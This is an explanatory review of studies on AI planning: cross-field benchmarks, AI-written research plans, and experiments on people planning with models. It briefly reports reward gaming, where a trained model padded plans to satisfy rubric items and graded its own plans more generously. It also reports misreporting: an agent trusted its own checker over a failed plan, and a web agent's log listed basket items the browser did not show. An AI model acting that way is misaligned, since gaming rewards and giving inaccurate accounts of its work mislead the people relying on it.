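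## Can they combine knowledge from different fields in one plan?

Many projects depend on facts from several fields that no single specialist would normally consider together. To plan one, a model has to know the facts, notice when a fact from one field restricts a step in another, and combine everything into a plan that works. These abilities are separate, so a good score on one is weak evidence of the other two.

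### A laboratory project

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new compound slows the growth of a dangerous bacterium. The main experiment takes three weeks, and three facts affect its timing:

- The compound takes two weeks to arrive and spoils four weeks later.
- The safety committee takes six weeks to approve work with the bacterium, and its approval covers only the number of cultures stated in the application.
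- The number of cultures depends on how much bacterial growth varies naturally. The laboratory can measure this in a two-week pilot study with a harmless strain, which needs no approval.

For an experiment that compares two groups, a common rule for the number of cultures in each group is

n ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. (The 16 assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.) If σ and δ are equal, each group needs 16 cultures. If growth varies twice as much, each group needs 64, and an approval for 16 doesn't cover the experiment.

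Together, these facts determine the order of the steps. The pilot comes first because the application needs its result. The laboratory applies after two weeks and gets its approval after eight. If it orders the compound after six weeks, the compound arrives with the approval, and the experiment finishes in week 11. If it ordered on the first day to allow for slow delivery, the compound would spoil two weeks before the approval.

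A knowledge test might ask how long the compound keeps, what the committee requires and how to calculate a sample size. Each question indicates which fact is needed. In planning, the model has to identify links between facts without that prompt, such as a statistical formula affecting a safety form. A model could answer all three questions correctly and still schedule the compound order for day one, when the compound might expire before the committee approves the study.

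### From one Wikipedia page to another

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use knowledge of how subjects connect. The model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another by following links, in at most 30 steps. At each step it gets the titles of up to 50 links and the pages it has already visited, but not the article text. One game led from Pierrefitte-sur-Aire, a small French commune, to fibrin, a protein in blood clots. Gemini 3 chose the link to France and planned to continue through health care, medicine and blood.

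The researchers sorted the games by the length of the shortest route. These are the shares that six of the models completed:

| Model | Easy (3–4 links) | Medium (5–6 links) | Hard (7–8 links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.0% | 54.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
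| LLaMA 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |

Ziomek and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge separately from their use of it, by asking whether one page linked directly to another for 1,000 pairs of pages. Among models without reasoning training, those that answered better also tended to complete more games. Reasoning models had completion rates up to 20 percentage points higher than expected from their answers. This suggests they use similar knowledge better, although recognising a link is easier than thinking of one.

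In hard games, the models often returned to pages they had already visited. Gemini 3 did so in 86% of hard games and completed only about a tenth of those, but it completed every hard game in which it never repeated a page. Ziomek and colleagues conclude that models plan well but replan badly. However, the link between repeating pages and failing is partly automatic, because a failed game always lasts the full 30 steps, which leaves more time to repeat a page.

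In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, an Indian village. It knew that the village was in the Bawal area of Rewari district, but it spent most of the game switching between the pages for Bawal and Rewari because it didn't know which page had the link. Hard games may depend heavily on knowing which pages link to the target, because a page seven or eight clicks away is probably obscure and has few links to it. The 29% is therefore weak evidence about how well a model combines major fields such as chemistry and statistics. The hard games also have no human score for comparison. On a set of easier public games, people succeeded 98.5% of the time, while the three models tested succeeded every time and took fewer unnecessary steps.

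### Satellites and the laws of motion

A wrong turn on Wikipedia costs a few steps, whereas in space planning a physical limit can make the whole schedule invalid. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AstroReason-Bench*, had AI agents schedule satellites and ground antennas. A satellite has to turn between photographs, for example, and the time this takes depends on the angle θ, its top turning speed ω and its acceleration α:

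t = 2√(θ/α) if θ is less than ω²/α, and t = θ/ω + ω/α otherwise

Suppose a satellite can turn at up to 1° per second and accelerate at 0.5° per second squared. A 30° turn takes 32 seconds, plus time to settle. In low orbit, the satellite travels about 240 km in 32 seconds, so the second target may already be out of view. The schedule also has to allow for battery charge, data storage and the times when a ground station is in range.

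The first version of the study, from January 2026, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents could write programs and had two hours per case. One task was to divide time among missions on the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft. The score is the square root of the average U² over all missions, where U is the share of its requested time that a mission doesn't get. A lower score is better. Squaring U penalises unfairness, so the score is 0.5 if two missions each get half their time, but 0.71 if one gets everything and the other nothing.

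The agents scored 0.53 to 0.59. Two simple scheduling rules scored 0.87 and 0.89, and a specialised solver scored 0.30. Every agent left at least one mission with no antenna time. The solver had much more time than the agents, running for about 20 hours.

A later version of the paper, which renames the benchmark AstroAgentBench, reports much better results for the agents. It tests five newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on seven types of task. The best agents approached or beat the reference solvers on several types, though even strong systems did worse on some tasks involving geometry or the design of a satellite network. The improvement can't all be attributed to better models, because most of the tasks changed too. The reference solvers don't guarantee the best possible schedule, and there were only five cases of each type.

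The successful agents wrote a solver for each case and used the benchmark's official checker to correct it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own model of the satellites' orbits, and the checker reported a camera angle of 30.041°, above the 30° limit. The agent replaced its calculation with a more accurate one, and its final plan was valid and scored well. In another run, an agent planning pairs of photographs for 3D images relied on a checker it had written itself. Its checker found no problems, but the plan was invalid and scored zero.

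Of the 175 runs, 12.6% ended with an invalid plan and 9.1% with a valid plan that scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 never used the official checker in 12 of its 25 cases on five of the task types. The physics isn't obscure, and the agents could look up the rules, so many failures probably came from applying the rules inexactly. GPT-5 likewise did worse at scheduling the data-centre move than at abstract problems.

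### When two fields use different notation

Chemists use *retrosynthesis* to plan how to make a molecule, working backwards from the target to ingredients they already have. In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could turn this into a planning problem in PDDL, where each reaction is an action whose preconditions are the ingredients and whose effect is the product. The classical planner Fast Downward then looks for a route.

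The researchers started from 368 known routes, with molecules written in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule's structure in a line of text. When seven models had to write PDDL directly from SMILES, the planner found no valid route for any of them. The researchers then split the job into three stages: match each molecule to a simple identifier, list what goes into and comes out of each reaction, and write the PDDL. With correct input at every stage, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 reached 100%. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 also reached 100% when each stage used the model's own output from the stage before.

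Yoo and colleagues conclude that the models can plan and that the main obstacle is translating between notations. SMILES allows several spellings of the same molecule, so ethanol can be CCO or OCC, and a planner given both would treat them as different substances. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O, which can't serve as a name in PDDL because PDDL uses brackets as punctuation. One inconsistent name can leave the planner without a route, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the models got most of the chemistry wrong.

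The study is good evidence for translating in stages, but its 100% result hardly tests whether a model can combine chemical knowledge with planning. Fast Downward did the search, and the benchmark includes only routes whose reactions are all in a fixed set, so the models didn't have to invent any chemistry. DeepSeek V3.2 got only 79% of the SMILES strings exactly right and still solved every problem, presumably because the planner needs consistent names rather than correct structures.

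### Research plans on paper

Writing a research plan comes closer to the laboratory project, because a good plan has to combine knowledge of the subject with statistics, cost and time. Research plans are also much harder to score. A validator can check a delivery plan in a moment, but testing a research plan can take months, so most studies rely on expert opinion.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tried to train a model to write better plans. They used a language model to extract a research goal and a rubric from each of thousands of papers. Each rubric listed ten things a good plan should include. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote plans for these goals without seeing the rubrics, and a frozen copy of the same model used the rubrics to grade them. The reward was the share of rubric items the plan satisfied, minus a penalty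 for exceeding 750 words.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. This is how often they chose the trained model's plan on each criterion:

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
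| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

The plans became more thorough but less practical, possibly because adding a step can satisfy another rubric item and so raise the reward. During training, the grades the model gave its own plans for cost and effort improved, while the grades from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, got worse. For the laboratory project, a plan could mention the delivery, the approval and the sample size, and still make the mistake of ordering the compound on day one. The grader also looked for overlooked flaws, but it would have had to notice this one on its own.

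Nobody carried out the plans, so the result rests on expert ratings alone. The same is true of the scores in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), which tested more recent systems. Across 30 expert evaluations, the plans averaged 3.57 out of 5 for novelty but only 2.80 for feasibility. Gemini 3 Pro and Google's Co-Scientist shared the highest novelty score, 4.17, and Co-Scientist had the highest feasibility score, 3.00. With so few evaluations, small differences between systems mean little. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that includes four models released in 2026, also has reviewers estimate whether a proposal is feasible and likely to succeed.

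Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and revise research hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested a version built on Gemini 2.0 in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. The system ranks its hypotheses in a tournament using Elo ratings, the method used to rank chess players. Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system spent more time on each goal. But the system also judges the matches, so the rise shows only that it rated its own ideas more highly over time.

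Biomedical experts wrote 11 research goals and compared the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on them. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but ranking four systems at random would give an average of 2.5. With only 11 goals, this is very little evidence that the experts preferred it. They rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) checks whether ideas anticipate where a field is going, rather than relying on ratings. AI-generated ideas covered 28.5% of the next year's leading keywords in their field, compared with 36.5% for human papers that followed up the same work. The comparison probably favors the human papers, which could draw on research published after the AI agents' cut-off. The measure can also miss good ideas that are unfashionable, and it doesn't test whether any of the ideas work.

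### When researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out the ideas, which the rating studies did not do. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, 24 from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the prompts used to elicit them had asked for projects that would take no more than three months. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details of the experiment but not the main method.

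Other experts had already rated the ideas on paper. A new group of 58 reviewers now judged the finished projects without knowing where each idea came from. The scores are out of 10:

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
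| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Their scores then fell significantly more, and ended up lower on every measure. With the 43 projects as the unit of comparison, the final differences aren't statistically significant. So the study shows that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

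Reviewers who see only an idea often assume that it will work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Those who saw the finished projects looked at the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. For both groups of ideas, the scores before and after were only weakly related, and the AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to be less exciting afterwards.

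Some AI ideas were also impractical. Six proposed having people evaluate the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of these ideas had scored highly in large part because it promised to use native speakers from different cultures. The plan evidently drew on knowledge that native speakers would improve the study, but it didn't account for the work of recruiting them in a three-month project. These changes explain only a small part of the gap, since it remained when Si and colleagues left out the six projects.

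The scores are a poor guide to what current models can do across fields, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and all the projects were in one narrow area. The finding about the reviewers is likely to last longer because it depends less on the model. If experts' ratings only weakly predicted results in a narrow field they knew well, their ratings are unlikely to be more accurate for projects that combine several fields.

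In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), AI models ran the experiments, which makes it much easier to test many ideas. The two tasks were improving a reinforcement-learning method and training a small language model. When GPT-5 carried out other models' ideas, 42% to 78% of the ideas ran successfully. The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B beat the starting method on both tasks. This is an experimental result rather than an opinion, but it doesn't show that a typical idea was any good, since only the best of the 50 was counted. Both tasks could also be scored automatically, unlike most research, including the work on which newer models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff.

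### Ideas that reached the laboratory

Co-Scientist's ideas have had some success in experiments. Gottweis and colleagues used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from its top 30 suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Some of the suggestions already had supporting evidence. One of the three successful drugs, binimetinib, had been tried in patients with the disease, with limited benefit.

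The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts again chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at an eighteenth of the dose needed to inhibit non-leukaemia cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed a much higher dose than the non-leukaemia cells, so the drug could do more harm than good against those types. The system also proposed seven drug combinations. Five worked better together than separately in one line of leukaemia cells, and three did in another.

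These success rates are hard to judge because there was no comparison group of drugs experts chose without the system. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against treating such results as broader discoveries. The results support the narrower claim that, with expert guidance, Co-Scientist produced candidates that worked in cell experiments.

The liver results are clearer evidence that Co-Scientist can connect fields. Gottweis and colleagues asked it for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts chose three of its suggested targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown models of the liver. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is an approved cancer treatment, so the system had linked knowledge about cancer to a different disease. But the results don't show whether Co-Scientist could have planned the laboratory work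 itself, because experts guided it and decided what to test, and the leukaemia experiments used established methods.

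## Do people plan better with a model's help?

Specialists chose which of Co-Scientist's suggestions to test, so its laboratory successes depended on their judgement as well as the software. Most people who plan with a model combine its output with their own judgement in a similar way. A model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people plan with it, because a person may reject a good plan, accept a bad one, or have information the model lacks, such as a traveller's need for step-free access.

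A study of such a team needs three results: the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, define the gain from working together as

gain = team's average − the higher of (people's average alone, model's average alone)

A positive gain can appear without anyone planning better than they or the model could alone. Suppose a model scores 50, and without it half of the people score 40 and the other half score 60. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average rises from 50 to 55, which is higher than both the model's score and the people's average without it.

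A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Baek and colleagues cite, found that teams of people and AI often fail to outperform whichever of the two does better alone.

### The plans people like and the plans that help

Models often choose badly among their own plans, and people may not choose any better. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 126 people and 300 questions, using an interface called Planorama. The questions were either school-level mathematics problems or trivia questions that require several facts, such as which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. GPT-4o and three other models of the time wrote two plans for each question, without giving away the answer.

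Participants first picked which of two plans they thought would help them more. The interface then gave them one of the two at random and showed it one step at a time. They had a calculator or a web search and three minutes to answer. In all, they compared plans 5,584 times and carried them out 4,388 times.

The *preferred* plan is the one that more people picked, and the *helpful* plan is the one that led to faster and more accurate answers. Different people used the two plans, so the researchers had to allow for differences in skill. They used a formula from educational testing:

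P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. If γ = 1, a person with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of success when β = 0 and a 50% chance when β = 1. A similar formula covers the time taken. Because the question is the same for both plans, the plan with the lower β is more helpful.

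This table shows how often each method picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reward model is trained to score answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots.

| Method of choosing | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

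These figures probably make the judges look worse than they were, because people tried each plan only about seven times. Suppose 80% of people succeed with one plan and 60% with the other. With seven attempts at each, the better plan would come out ahead only about 79% of the time (counting ties as half), so even a judge who always picked the better plan would seem wrong about 21% of the time.

Another result avoids this problem. The interface assigned plans at random, so Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they had picked with people who got the other one. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed, so people were not just choosing plans that suited them personally.

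Participants preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. In mathematics they also liked repetitive wording, which can make a plan look orderly, and in trivia they liked plans that reused words from the question. Features like these explained 12–14% of the variation in people's preferences but at most 5% of the variation in helpfulness. Shorter plans did help with trivia, though.

Most people preferred the less helpful plan on 129 questions. In one, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers per game, and the question is how many three-pointers she averages per game. The popular plan worked out totals for all 15 games before dividing, and 30% of the people who used it got the right answer. Everyone who used the other plan got the right answer. It divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, subtracted 4 points for free throws and 10 for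 two-pointers, and divided the remaining 9 by 3.

Some flaws appeared only when people carried out the plan. For the Auckland Aces question, most people preferred a plan with a single web search, but for one user that search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it succeeded. The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by the GPT-4o agent, to follow the least helpful plans. Most failed because of a mistake in carrying out a correct step, so a validator would have found nothing wrong with the step itself.

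The study is weaker evidence on whether having a plan helps at all. People who wrote their own plans were slower and less accurate, but they had chosen to do without the model's plan, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Answering a question with a plan is also a narrow form of planning, since nobody had to share a resource or coordinate with anyone else.

### Editing a plan before it runs

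Many AI agents show the user a plan and wait for approval before they act. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this arrangement with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 before and after editing. The last four columns give the share of correct results:

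| Task | Original plan | After editing | Agent alone | Person edits plan | Person corrects actions | Person does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
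| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing improved the worst plan slightly and made the three good ones worse. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped the second. Participants could have fixed this by splitting the step, and a tutorial had explained the rule, but few got the right result. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correcting its actions helped, though more than three-quarters of participants still got a wrong result.

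About 87% of participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted them, whether the plans were flawed or correct. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, since the flawed credit-card plan still led to the right result 78% of the time. Editing didn't make people's trust any more accurate, and it took more mental effort and left them less confident.

The agent used GPT-3.5, which solved none of the 360 planning tasks in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues. A newer model would probably write fewer flawed plans, so people would have fewer errors to fix and more chances to break a correct plan with a careless edit. The study also had no group that worked without the agent, so it can't show whether the agent helped.

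### Which mistakes do people catch?

People are more likely to notice a result that looks wrong than a mistake in a process that looks sensible. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people usually compare an agent's final screenshot with the result they expected, and look for the faulty step only if the two don't match. Some overlooked the original mistake because the agent kept going and they assumed it would correct itself.

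In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a technology company a web agent that showed its plan and then each action. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, participants working with the agent failed 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two.

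The researchers then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve other people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed "reasonable".

Programmers made similar mistakes in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people. When the agent's code had a defect that caused no visible failure, they often missed it and were highly confident in the result. Many had made only generic checks. Seeing that a program runs, for example, doesn't reveal a mistake that affects only unusual inputs.

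People check plans less carefully as they tire. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people repaired model-written plans in sessions that lasted up to 171 minutes. They checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted ones that merely looked plausible. More advanced editing tools, such as one that rewrote only a selected part of the plan, didn't produce better plans than basic editing.

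Asking people to examine a plan's assumptions might help them catch flaws, but the evidence is contradictory. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed plans for writing tasks. Some plans had a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and another had no prompt. The assumptions group accepted fewer flawed plans than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group with no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no prompt. Each type of error also appeared in a different task, so the study can't show whether a missing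 step is harder to spot than a wrong one.

### When people and a model did better together

The clearest success comes from inventory planning. Baek and colleagues had 69 people in a classroom experiment decide how much stock to order in each period of a simulated business. They had to allow for changing demand, the cost of storage and delays in delivery. A standard formula always recommended an order, and in some versions a language model reviewed the recommendation and gave its own advice. The score is based on profit:

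| Who made the decisions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula | 0.466 |
| Model, with the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, with the formula and the model's advice | 0.534 |
| Model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who had the model's advice on every decision scored about 10% higher than the person or the model alone, whichever did better. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. People who got advice only occasionally did not see this benefit.

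People seem to have contributed knowledge of circumstances the formula didn't account for. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The model sometimes made the same mistake, and participants ordered more than it recommended. In another game, participants ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

Baek and colleagues also estimate that at least 30–60% of people, depending on the game, did better with the model's advice than either they or the model would have done alone. Nobody played the same game both with and without advice, so the estimate compares groups. For example, if 70% of people would score below some level using the better of their own judgement and the model's, but only 40% of those with advice score below it, at least 30% must have gained. However, the researchers used the model's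 average score over 100 runs. Because its results vary, someone who accepted all its advice could beat that average by luck, so the true share may be lower than 30–60%. This problem doesn't affect the 10% gain, which compares averages.

The people without the model still had the formula's advice, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without any help. They also saw each period's demand and deliveries before ordering again, which gave them chances to notice mistakes that someone approving a complete plan wouldn't get.

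No known controlled trial makes all three comparisons for project schedules, delivery routes or research plans. The closest is *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment in which pairs of employees at the clothing company Gap had 30 minutes to write an action plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. It compares different ways of working with AI, so it can't show whether using AI at all improved the plans. One group also worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, which could explain part of any difference between them.
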